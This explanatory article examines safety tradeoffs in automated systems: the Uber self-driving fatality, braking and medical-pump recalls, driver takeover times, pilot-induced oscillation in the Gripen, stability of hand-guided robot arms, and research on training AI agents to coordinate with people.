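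Uber later changed its radars' frequency, agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority, and left the factory system on. It also removed the one-second wait and let the car brake to make a crash less severe. According to the NTSB, Uber said that false alarms did not increase as a result. But Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, initially on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result may not hold at the speed of the Tempe crash.

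### Who was to blame?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, because she had been distracted throughout the trip by her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. Her last look down lasted about five seconds and ended about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

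The board listed several contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little to counter their loss of vigilance, or *automation complacency*. Herzberg had crossed away from a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment, and Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez's only job was to watch the road. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone while the show played on her own phone, and that Uber should have put a second employee in the car. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber.

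An attentive operator, a better path prediction or Volvo's own brakes would each probably have prevented the death or made the crash much less severe, so asking what could have prevented it does not settle how to divide the blame. The case against Vasquez is strong because she had completed a three-week training course, knew she was not allowed to use a phone and had a clear view of the road.

Uber, however, had far more control over the risk. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this situation, but its software made no provision for it. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times, so a loss of vigilance was easy to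 foresee.

It seems fair to hold Vasquez responsible for neglecting her task and Uber responsible for making everyone's safety depend on it. Uber's wait could be safe only if the operator was already watching, and nothing in the car checked that she was. Even an attentive operator would have had to notice the danger without help, because the car's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Braking too readily

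Hyundai made the opposite mistake. It recalled 421,078 vehicles, mostly Tucsons from the 2025 and 2026 model years, because their automatic braking could start earlier than the driver expected, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. Hyundai attributed this to camera software that was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes. The early braking increased the risk of being hit from behind. By April 2026, Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of crashes in which closely following vehicles hit its cars from the rear, with four alleged injuries.

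No part had broken, and the remedy is new software that changes when the brakes activate and how close the vehicle ahead must be to trigger them. Hyundai opened an investigation in early 2025 after an owner's complaint and reproduced the braking in its own test vehicles that June. It proposed a service campaign in March 2026 and decided on a recall in May after feedback from the regulator.

The reports come to about one for every 1,100 vehicles, though many drivers probably never report an unnecessary stop. The filing doesn't include the number of crashes that early braking prevented, so readers can't tell from it whether the old setting did more harm than good overall. It does show that a false intervention can have much worse effects than annoyance.

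Retuning helps only if real dangers look different from harmless events in the data. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V833* (2025) describes another Hyundai recall, this one for sudden braking during assisted lane changes. In cars of one silver colour, signals from the front corner radars could reflect off aluminium. If a reflection looks exactly like a nearby vehicle, no threshold will separate the two.

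### Pumps that alarm too little or too much

Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's vein. If something blocks the line between the fluid bag and the pump (an upstream occlusion), the patient gets too little of the drug or none. The pump should sound an alarm so a nurse can clear the blockage.

On two Baxter infusion pump models, the occlusion alarm sometimes sounded falsely and sometimes failed to sound. IVTEAM's *Baxter infusion pump recall reported by FDA* reproduces a 2022 notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the missed alarms. After a nurse acknowledged an occlusion alarm, the pump adjusted its detection for the rest of that infusion. If the nurse restarted the pump without fully clearing the line, the alarm might not sound again. Over five years, Baxter had received 51 reports of serious injuries and three of deaths potentially associated with the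 problem.

A year later, the same models were producing too many alarms. FDA's *Baxter Healthcare Corporation Recalls SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pumps* describes a recall of 22,769 devices after software upgrades led to more reports of false occlusion alarms. Such alarms can interrupt treatment, which is dangerous for a patient who depends on a life-sustaining drug. Baxter received three reports of serious injury potentially associated with the false alarms and arranged to restore the pumps' earlier software. According to ONS Voice, a publication for cancer nurses, the company also acknowledged that the alarms contributed to clinicians' fatigue.

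The injury counts do not show which setting was safer, because the first set covers five years and the second probably a much shorter period, and in both sets the pump is only a possible cause. But the two recalls show how hard it is to find a safe setting when silence and interruption can both harm the patient.

An insulin pump poses the same problem, because stopping it is not a safe response to a suspected fault. Tandem's Mobi pump has a small motor that vibrates to alert the user. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* explains that the software checks the current through this motor and declares a malfunction if the current is out of range. Some versions declared a malfunction when the motor was working. A declared malfunction stops insulin delivery, so a false alarm could cut off insulin that the patient needed. MedTech Dive reports that Tandem had told the regulator of four serious injuries.

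Timing also matters in these pumps because they dose according to glucose sensor readings. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) describes a pump in which delayed readings could trigger a switch to a simpler mode. In that mode, the pump gave only background insulin and the meal doses that the user requested. It no longer corrected high glucose or reduced the dose when glucose was low, unless the user entered a blood test result. The FDA attributed the problem to software change control, so this is closer to a fault than to a badly chosen setting. Even so, any pump of this type needs a limit on how old a reading it can rely on, and a fallback that is safe for a patient who has not noticed the switch.

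### How much warning does a driver need?

How much notice a driver gets when a car hands back control depends on the driver's role. For driver-assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, the United Nations regulation published on EUR-Lex keeps the driver responsible throughout. A late warning is therefore compatible with the driver's role under that regulation, even if the warning is useless, as it was in the Philadelphia crash.

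An automated lane keeping system drives the car, and the driver may do something else. If it reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. According to the Institute of Transport Administration's *DfT concern over 10-second rule for all-lane keeping systems* (2025), current rules give the driver ten seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must slow down, switch on its hazard lights and eventually stop. UN Regulation 157, which MarkLines reproduces, also requires the car to suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in displays as soon as it issues the demand, but this doesn't affect the driver's own phone.

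A car at 70 mph covers about 313 metres in ten seconds, while the longest-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres. A car with similar sensors could give ten seconds' notice of something it already knew about, such as mapped roadworks, but not of an obstacle it first had to detect. It has to deal with that obstacle without the driver's help, and the regulation requires the system to manage all situations, including failures, while it is active. Giving more notice also means relying on less certain predictions, so drivers would probably get more unnecessary requests.

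Britain's Department for Transport commissioned an experiment on whether ten seconds is enough time to take over from a self-driving car. The resulting study, *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), tested 97 people in driving simulators at two universities. While the car drove itself on a motorway, participants did things such as reading, eating popcorn or using a phone. The car then prompted them to take over for roadworks or congestion. The researchers had not told them about the ten-second rule.

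Many participants tried to take over quickly, but some took more than ten seconds because they were slow to respond or put things away carefully. A wordsearch, popcorn or a phone in a cradle delayed the response significantly in the roadworks scenario and less in congestion. The two scenarios differed by less than half a second, but a car on a motorway travels about 15 metres in half a second.

Phone users were among the quickest to take control, but some kept using the phone after they started driving and may not have understood what the situation required. Eye tracking showed that participants rarely checked their mirrors after the takeover request. A rule based only on how soon the driver takes the wheel would count many of these takeovers as successes.

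The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* describes an earlier simulator study, which tested 26 drivers at 70 mph and also found a wide range of response times. Drivers busy with another task took longer. Professor Stanton, a co-author of the study, said designers should allow for the full range of responses, not just the average. A limit set at the median would be too short for half the drivers. Both studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants know researchers are watching. Drivers on a real motorway who have not touched the wheel for an hour may respond differently.

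Some drivers will exceed any time limit for taking over, so what the car does next matters as much as the length of the limit. A car that stops on a motorway because its driver did not respond can endanger the traffic behind it. The Department for Transport wants better ways to measure whether drivers understand the situation, and thresholds for deciding when a takeover is safe. Such a test could also wrongly keep control from a driver who is ready or return it to one who is not.

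## Why can a machine that is stable alone become unstable in a person's hands?

When a person guides a machine continuously, each responds to the other's movements. If the machine responds too late, the person's corrections can sustain or amplify an oscillation instead of stopping it, even though the machine would be steady if the person let go. Such oscillations have destroyed fighter aircraft, and they also make robot arms shake while people guide them.

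### Gain, lag and margins

A pilot who sees the nose 2 degrees too high pushes the stick forward, looks at the result and adjusts again. This is a *feedback loop*, because the aircraft's movement determines the pilot's next input, which determines the aircraft's next movement. *Gain* is the size of a response relative to its input, so a pilot who moves the stick twice as far for the same error has twice the gain. *Phase lag* is how far a response trails an oscillating input, measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. A quarter-second delay is a lag of 45 degrees if each cycle takes two seconds, but 90 degrees if each takes one.

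If the total lag around the loop reaches 180 degrees, the push meant to lower a high nose arrives when the nose is already low and drives it lower. The oscillation then grows if the gain around the whole loop is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Most such loops are therefore stable if their gain is below 1 at the frequency where the lag reaches 180 degrees. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop became unstable. The *phase margin* is how much the lag could increase, at the frequency where the gain is 1, before the loop became unstable.

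In the simplest model, the pilot moves the stick in proportion to the error, and the nose turns at a speed proportional to the stick's deflection. The nose's angle always trails its turning speed by 90 degrees, so a total delay of τ seconds only has to add another 90 to bring the lag to 180. This happens at a frequency of π/(2τ) radians per second (2π radians is one cycle). The US National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997) puts τ at about 0.3 seconds for an aircraft with excellent handling. The limit is then about 5 radians per second, or one cycle every 1.2 seconds. Only about 0.1 seconds of the delay comes from the aircraft, and the rest comes from the pilot, without whom this loop wouldn't exist.

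According to the National Research Council, a pilot who is flying precisely has a gain margin of about 1.5 and a phase margin of about 25 degrees, which leaves little room for extra lag. In one set of flight tests, pilots rated the handling of two versions of an aircraft on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). They gave one version 2, 2 and 3. They gave the other, which had much more lag in fast manoeuvres, 8, 10 and 8, and it went into oscillation several times.

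Engineers call this a *pilot-induced oscillation*, although the pilot may have done nothing unusual. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (SHK, Sweden's accident investigation board, 1993) describes the pilot as merely a machine element in the control system during such an oscillation. The pilot cannot stop it by an effort of will, only by letting go of the stick. *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* (Klyde, McRuer and Myers, 1995) explains how the pilot becomes locked in. At first, the pilot reacts to each error after a delay. Once the swings become regular, the pilot anticipates them and can match them with almost no lag, up to about three cycles per second. The oscillation then settles at the frequency where the aircraft's own lag reaches 180 degrees.

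### When a control surface cannot keep up

An actuator can move a control surface only up to some maximum speed, its *rate limit*. Designers often add a lower limit in software to protect the hardware. Suppose the surface receives a sinusoidal command with amplitude A and frequency ω. The command's highest speed is Aω. If this is well above the rate limit R, the surface moves at full speed all the time, first one way and then the other, so its position traces a triangular wave. The lag follows in three steps:

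1. Half a cycle lasts π/ω seconds, so the surface travels πR/ω from one extreme to the other. Its amplitude is half of that, πR/(2ω).
2. The surface keeps rising as long as the command is above it. It reverses only when the falling command meets it.
3. By then the command is an angle φ past its peak and has fallen to A cos φ. This must equal the surface's amplitude, so A cos φ = πR/(2ω).

The surface therefore peaks later than the command by

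φ = arccos(πR / (2Aω))

If the surface is limited to 40 degrees per second and the command has an amplitude of 20 degrees and a frequency of 6 radians per second (about one cycle per second), the command's rate peaks at 120 degrees per second, three times the limit. The fraction in the formula is then 0.52, which gives a phase lag of about 58 degrees, or 0.17 seconds.

The formula applies only if the surface is always moving at its rate limit. This requires the command to be moving at least as fast as R when the surface catches up with it, so Aω must be at least 1.86R. The lag at 1.86R is already about 32 degrees, so as the command's peak speed rises from R to 1.86R, the lag grows from zero to more than the pilot's usual margin of 25 degrees. The National Research Council estimates that a pilot close to the limit may use up the whole margin by moving the stick 10 to 20% further. Klyde and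 colleagues note that the formula is exact for a limit in software. For a real actuator with some lag of its own, the formula is an approximation and can understate the total lag.

Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), in *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft*, give 45 degrees as the typical phase margin for a modern unstable fighter such as Saab's JAS 39 Gripen. A further 58 degrees of lag would exceed that margin. The comparison is rough, because the values in the example are not the Gripen's and because the limit also lowers the gain. In the example, the surface moves about 10.5 degrees each way instead of 20. The sinusoidal part of this movement, which is what matters for stability, is 4R/(πAω) of the command, or 42%. On an aircraft that is stable by itself, lower gain can help calm an oscillation. But the Gripen's aerodynamics are unstable, so its computer has to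 correct the aircraft constantly. Such an aircraft needs a minimum amount of correction, and losing more than half of what the computer commands could be dangerous in itself.

The first flight of the X-15 rocket plane, an unpowered glide in 1959, showed how easily designers could overlook this. The nose began to pitch up and down severely just before landing. Klyde and Mitchell report in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations* that the aircraft showed no tendency to oscillate when assessed by standard criteria, which ignore rate limits. The control surfaces could move at most 15 degrees per second, and the aircraft oscillated at 3.3 radians per second. The formula gives the following values for different command amplitudes.

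| Amplitude of command | Peak speed of command | Added lag | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 10°/s | none | 100% |
| 6° | 20°/s | small | slightly reduced |
| 9° | 30°/s | 38° | 64% |
| 12° | 40°/s | 53° | 48% |
| 15° | 50°/s | 62° | 39% |

Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild (2021), in *Effect of Actuator Saturation on Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, simulated the same aircraft with a pilot who responds in proportion to the error. Without a rate limit, the system stayed stable up to a pilot gain of 7.1. With the limit, it could oscillate indefinitely at any gain above 2.4. Between these two values, a small disturbance died out but a large one could start a lasting oscillation, so a test with only small disturbances could easily miss the hazard. Once the oscillation started, the pilot had to reduce the gain below 2.4 to end it. With a faster actuator, a larger disturbance was needed to start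 the oscillation, and the oscillation was larger, but the threshold stayed at 2.4. This makes sense because the lag depends only on the ratio of Aω to R.

But rate limits do not always cause trouble. Klyde and Mitchell describe flight tests from 1997 with limits from 10 to 157 degrees per second. One version of the test aircraft, which responded quickly and was stable without electronic help, resisted oscillation until the limit was extremely low. One pilot preferred this version with a limit of 20 degrees per second to the same version with no limit, because the limit softened an abrupt response. An oscillation that starts for another reason can also drive the control surfaces to their maximum speed, so a flight recording that shows them at that speed doesn't prove that the limit started the oscillation.

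### The Gripen crashes

On 2 February 1989, the first Gripen prototype began to swing violently from side to side as it was about to land from its sixth flight, according to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*. It crashed, and the pilot, Lars Rådeström, survived. Four years later, he lost control again while flying the first production Gripen in a display over central Stockholm. SHK found that deficiencies in the control system caused both crashes.

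The Stockholm crash, on 8 August 1993, began as Rådeström was leaving a slow left turn. He moved the stick to the right to level the wings, about as far as in rehearsal. But the stick was already 2 degrees to the right, so it briefly reached full deflection. The stick also became more sensitive beyond 5 degrees. The aircraft's rolling acceleration was about 25% higher than in rehearsal, and it rolled past level. A function that kept the control surfaces away from their end stops caused the roll command to affect pitch as well, and for a moment the nose did not drop as he had commanded. He moved the stick further forward and to the left. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the aircraft's response fell further behind his commands, a feeling he later compared to sitting on top of a ball.

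He then pulled back to level the aircraft, but because of the delays, the automatic stabilisation was raising the nose at the same moment. The nose rose so fast that the control surfaces could not stop it, even with the stick fully forward. The aircraft was out of control about 2.5 seconds after he began to leave the turn, and he ejected within 6.2 seconds. The aircraft hit a cycle path on the island of Långholmen. About 15 people reported injuries, most of them minor, but one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

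The aircraft had a light to warn the pilot when its control surfaces stayed at maximum speed too long. The designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms from certain sensors, without analysing how the delay would affect each one. By the time the light came on, the pilot could no longer correct the aircraft's attitude. Uber's one-second wait was also meant to prevent false alarms, and it too used up the time in which a response could have helped.

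Little else could have warned him. The stick was spring-loaded and gave no feedback about the surfaces, and he could move it as fast as he liked. SHK describes the Gripen's handling as almost binary, since it flew normally until it suddenly became uncontrollable. Rådeström had broken two limits of the display programme. His angle of attack averaged 21.7 degrees, above the maximum of 20, and he descended to 230 metres, below the minimum of 300. But SHK traced the project's crashes ultimately to Saab's failure to analyse poor handling correctly during validation. Saab had relied mainly on simulators to approve the handling. When three test pilots made comparable landings in the simulator and in the aircraft, all three moved the stick less in the simulator, so simulator tests can easily miss a problem that only large stick movements cause.

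Saab's remedy was a filter in the control software. Normally, a surface at its rate limit keeps moving towards the old command after the pilot has reversed the stick. In the patent *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system*, the software measures the difference between the rate limiter's input and output, smooths this signal and subtracts it from the incoming command. This keeps the difference small, so the surface can reverse soon after the stick does. The surface still can't move any faster, and its position may temporarily differ from what the stick commands. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that such filters recover much of the lost phase with little of this temporary error.

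Flight International reported that the new Gripen software had 11 filters, covering pitch, roll and yaw, and had completed 30 test flights. Another Gripen crashed in September 1999, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute that loss to rate limits too. But the investigators' early account, SHK's *Information about the accident on Sept 20, 1999*, describes an aircraft that flew through another Gripen's wake during combat training and ended up in a steep dive too low to recover. The crash is therefore weak evidence that the filters failed. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, still calls rate limiting the most significant source of such oscillations in aircraft with electronic controls.

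### A robot arm guided by hand

A worker can guide some robot arms by pushing on a handle. A sensor measures the force, and the controller calculates how an imaginary object would move under that force. The motors then move the arm the same way. Engineers call this *admittance control*. The imaginary object has a mass M and a damping B, a resistance proportional to speed. The real arm follows the calculated speed with a lag T, the time it takes to make up about two-thirds of a sudden change.

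The worker's own arm behaves roughly like a spring of stiffness K. If the robot moves the hand by x metres, the arm pushes back with a force of Kx newtons. The robot responds to this force by moving, which changes the force, so the two form a loop. At a frequency ω, the lags around it are:

- arctan(ωM/B) from the virtual mass,
- arctan(ωT) from the motors,
- 90 degrees because position trails speed.

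They add up to 180 degrees when ω² = B/(MT). The gain around the loop is K divided by ω, by √(B² + ω²M²) and by √(1 + ω²T²). At that frequency it comes to KMT/(B(M + BT)). The loop is stable if this is below 1, which means

K < B/T + B²/M

With a virtual mass of 5 kg, damping of 20 newton-seconds per metre and a lag of 0.05 seconds, the limit is 400 + 80 = 480 newtons per metre. Raising the damping to 50 raises the limit to 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 newtons per metre.

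In *Towards Collaborative Drilling with a Cobot Using Admittance Controller*, Aydin, Sirintuna and Basdogan (2020) used earlier measurements to set the upper limit of human arm stiffness at 401 newtons per metre. With damping of 20, the robot would be only just stable with the stiffest arm. If its lag doubled to 0.1 seconds, the highest arm stiffness at which it stayed stable would fall to 280 newtons per metre, and a tense user could make it oscillate.

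People naturally tighten opposing muscles in the arm to steady something, such as a robot that starts to shake. This stiffens the arm, so it produces more force for the same movement, which raises the gain of the feedback loop between person and machine. A nervous user who grips harder can therefore start an oscillation or make it worse, and relaxing the arm may end it.

More damping raises the limit but makes the robot harder to move. At a steady speed v, the user has to push with a force of Bv. At half a metre per second, this is 10 newtons with damping of 20 and 25 newtons with damping of 50. The robot needs much more damping if it also touches something hard. For drilling into strand board, Aydin and colleagues allowed for a combined stiffness of up to 17,000 newtons per metre. By the formula above, this would require damping of about 246, and the user would have to push with 123 newtons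 to keep the same speed, roughly the force needed to lift 12.5 kg.

The formula also suggests that a larger virtual mass makes the robot less stable, but Tebaldi, Onfiani and Biagiotti (2025) found the opposite in *On the Analysis of Stability, Sensitivity and Transparency in Variable Admittance Control*. They tested a Franka Emika arm that people guided along a fixed path, with virtual masses from 0.3 to 0.9 kg and damping from 0.5 to 1.5 newton-seconds per metre. At the lowest mass and damping, the arm shook at about 30 cycles per second. More mass reduced the shaking, and more damping reduced it further.

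Frequency probably explains the difference. The 5 kg example would oscillate at about 1.4 cycles per second. At 30 cycles per second, a virtual mass of 0.3 kg contributes nearly its full 90 degrees of lag, so more mass adds almost no lag and mainly makes the robot respond less. The simple formula also leaves out real robots' flexible joints, delays and limited motor speed. It helps explain why stiffness and lag are dangerous, but it is not useful for choosing a robot's settings.

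### Damping that changes during the task

A robot could use low damping most of the time and raise it when oscillation threatens. Talignani Landi, Ferraguti and colleagues (2017), in *Admittance Control Parameter Adaptation for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, compared the robot's actual motion with the motion that its virtual mass and damping should have produced. When the user stiffened an arm, the two diverged. The software detected this after 0.165 seconds on average and then raised the mass and damping together. The robot settled within 0.3 to 0.4 seconds of the start of the oscillation. The researchers found the detection threshold by trial, and setting it involves a tradeoff between false alarms and late detection.

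Tebaldi and colleagues avoid detection by changing the settings with speed. At low speed, when the user mostly has to accelerate the virtual mass, their controller uses little mass and more damping. At high speed, when the user mostly works against damping, it uses more mass and less damping. They chose average values 50% above a setting at the edge of instability. Average effort was 0.28 on their measure, the same as at that edge, whereas fixed settings at the higher values required 0.38. The extra stability therefore required no extra effort from the user, at least on this one guided path.

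Other researchers try to infer what the person wants. In *A control scheme for collaborative object transportation* (2025), a person and a four-legged robot carry an object together. The controller multiplies the person's force by the robot's velocity to get the power flowing from the person to the robot. It lowers the damping when this power is positive, which means the person is leading, and raises it when the power is negative, which means the person is opposing the motion. This makes the robot easy to lead and helps it stop when the person resists.

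*Compliance while resisting* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot controller that imitates a fluid that is soft to a gentle touch and hard when struck. The robot follows a guiding hand but resists a sudden blow, such as a ball hitting its arm. A controller with constant damping gave way to impacts. An earlier nonlinear controller resisted moderate impacts, but it could start to oscillate by itself when a pull and an impact came together. The new controller remained stable in the same tests. A rule that changes the damping can therefore cause oscillation, and testing pulls and impacts separately would not reveal it.

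A robot can also cause the stiffness in its user that makes it unstable. *Postural Virtual Fixtures for Ergonomic Physical Interactions with Supernumerary Robotic Bodies* (2026) describes a robot that resists its user's movements to encourage better posture. This resistance can make the user tense up, which can start an oscillation. The designers therefore made the damping increase as the user moves further from the recommended posture.

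Researchers disagree about which setting to change. Tebaldi and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found two studies that favoured changing only the mass, one that favoured changing only the damping, and several that changed both in proportion so that the robot would feel familiar. The studies used different robots and tasks, and the two frequencies above show that the same change can have opposite effects in different systems.

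### Guaranteeing stability with any user

In the late 1980s, the engineers Edward Colgate and Neville Hogan worked out a stability condition that doesn't require measuring the person's arm. The machine must be *passive*, meaning that at the point where the person holds it, it never gives out more energy than it has taken in plus any it stored at the start. For a machine with fixed, linear behaviour, this means force and velocity at the handle are never more than 90 degrees out of phase at any frequency. Such a machine remains stable when coupled to any passive object, however stiff or heavy. If it fails the condition, some passive object can make it unstable.

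The guarantee follows from adding up the lags, as before. A passive arm and a passive robot each contribute at most 90 degrees of lag, so together they cannot exceed 180. Equivalently, an oscillation can't grow if neither side supplies energy. The muscles in a living arm do supply energy, but engineers assume that the arm still acts passively at the frequencies where robots tend to shake. This assumption is reasonable for fast shaking, because deliberate arm movements are usually below about two cycles per second, but it is less certain for slow oscillations.

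Passivity is a safe but conservative condition because it requires stability with every possible spring, including ones far stiffer than any person. The 5 kg robot fails it whatever its damping, because its virtual mass and motors together lag by more than 90 degrees at every frequency above √(B/(MT)). Yet with damping of 50, the robot would be stable with a spring nearly four times as stiff as the stiffest arm. Designers who insist on passivity usually have to accept a robot that is heavier to move. Delays and the digital controller's time steps also make strict passivity hard to achieve.

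Another difficulty is that raising the virtual mass M while the arm is moving adds energy the operator did not supply, because a mass moving at speed v has energy ½Mv². Talignani Landi and colleagues show that the damping B absorbs this energy as long as the mass grows no faster than 2B kilograms per second. With B = 5 and a time step of 3 milliseconds, the mass can grow by only 0.03 kg per step, which may be too slow to stop an oscillation.

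They therefore added an *energy tank*, a running total of the energy that the damping has absorbed. The controller may draw on this total to raise the mass faster, and in their tests it could add up to 1.5 kg in a single step. They capped the total at 5 joules. Without a cap, a robot that had moved calmly for an hour could build up a large enough total to move violently and still count as passive.

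Another method measures the energy flowing through the handle and adds damping only when the robot has released too much energy. Aydin and colleagues point out that noisy measurements make this energy hard to estimate and that the sudden damping can disturb the user.

They gave up the guarantee of stability with every possible partner and instead used known limits on the stiffness, mass and damping of the arm and the workpiece. This allows a lighter robot, but the designer has to check combinations of extreme values. In their analysis, more damping in the person's arm or the workpiece sometimes made the system less stable, contrary to the usual assumption. The result also holds only within the chosen limits, so a robot checked for a free human arm with a stiffness of up to 401 newtons per metre may still oscillate when the worker presses its drill against a board.

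## How can training produce a bad partner?

The hazards described so far came from rules and settings that engineers chose directly. Engineers shape a trained policy's behaviour indirectly, by choosing its training partners and reward. The resulting machine can score well in training and still work badly with a person. Training on users' approval creates another problem, and retraining can spoil a partnership that already works.

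### The wrong partner in training

Suppose a robot and a person walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. They pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Otherwise they bump into each other. If the robot keeps left with probability *p* and its partner does so with probability *q*, they pass with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

In *self-play*, a machine trains with copies of itself, so *q* equals *p* and the formula becomes *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is lowest when *p* is one half and rises as *p* moves towards 0 or 1, so training pushes *p* to one of those two values. Small accidents at the start determine which one. The finished robot passes its own copy every time, but if two teams train robots separately, the two robots will favour the same side only half the time.

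Suppose a robot that learned to keep left meets a person who keeps right 90% of the time. They pass each other successfully only 10% of the time. A robot that chose a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, and one that always kept right would succeed 90% of the time. Training has made the robot worse than chance with this person, and self-play did not reveal this problem because the robot scored perfectly there.

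Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where wrongly assuming that a human will play well matters much less because an opponent's mistakes help the machine. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the machine plans for a skilled opponent, which would earn it 3 points, but it gets 7 if the human errs. In the cooperative game, it plans for the human to make the best move, which would earn it 8 points, but it gets only 1 if the human does something else.

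### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish, which earns both of them 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens. In some, the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in one, neither can make a soup alone.

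The researchers trained some agents by self-play, others in a small population of agents that all learned together, and a third kind with a *human model*, a network that imitated recordings of people playing with each other. They had about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and used half to build this training partner and half to build a separate stand-in for a person, which they kept for testing. The agents trained without human data did very well with partners like themselves. With the stand-in, they struggled to match a network that merely copied human play, and the agent trained with the human model did much better.

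The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. The researchers had excluded 41 games, mainly because many people had watched the agent or obstructed it instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

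The effect was probably smaller partly because people adapted to the machine. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one particular direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. When a person went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person gave way. The score counts only soups, so it doesn't measure this extra work by the human. On a screen, such a collision wastes a few moves, but a factory robot that kept coming until the worker stepped aside could injure someone.

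Self-play can also produce an agent that learns only half of the job. *PopGen* (2026) reports how agents behaved with scripted partners in another version of the game, where a cook also has to start the pot. With a partner that only filled pots, the self-play agent fetched about 22 dishes per game but never started a pot and served no soup. With a partner that served soup but never fetched an onion, the self-play agent didn't fetch any either. An agent trained with a more varied population put about five onions in pots per game with that second partner, but it still served less than one soup per game with the partner that only filled pots.

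### Remedies for partner mismatch

One remedy targets arbitrary choices such as left or right. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point, while the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, because its copy will choose the same lever. A stranger trained the same way will match that choice only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Two strangers who both choose the tenth lever get 0.9 every time.

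Other-Play makes training favour the lever that differs from the rest. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are changes of label that make no difference to play. In each training game, the program relabels the partner's world at random, so a convention that depends on a label stops working.

Hu and colleagues tried this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players cannot see their own cards and must rely on limited hints from their partners. The researchers shuffled the card colours in training and also tested an added task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable. They trained 12 agents with each method.

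| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

A developer who looked only at scores with training partners would think the four methods were equally good. The difference also appeared when the agents played with people. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. They lost early in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

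Other-Play cannot solve the corridor problem in a single meeting. If the partner's left and right are swapped half the time, the robot gets past the partner half the time, whatever it does. The robot can do better only by watching the partner before choosing a side, and it needs training that rewards watching.

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent to adapt to varied partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting values. They saved each agent at the start, middle and end of its training, then trained a new agent with all 96 versions as partners. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. The separately trained partners had different conventions, and the unfinished versions represented unskilled people. Without the unfinished versions, the number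 of soups served per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a stand-in for a human, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner.

In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent served more soups than any of the alternatives, including an agent trained with a human model, and people preferred it. One participant noticed that some other partners seemed to get stuck "until I moved out of their way". The result does not show that human data are useless, because the human models came from only five recorded games per kitchen, half of which the researchers kept for testing.

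### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens, because habits tied to one layout would fail in others. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate billions of kitchens. In a study with 80 people, their self-play agent scored higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent, even though only the latter had trained in the two test kitchens. An agent trained in those kitchens by a third method scored higher still. But people rated the agent trained across many kitchens better as a partner, particularly for adapting to them and not frustrating them. In 100 new kitchens, the agents that had trained in only one kitchen scored nothing when paired with other agents.

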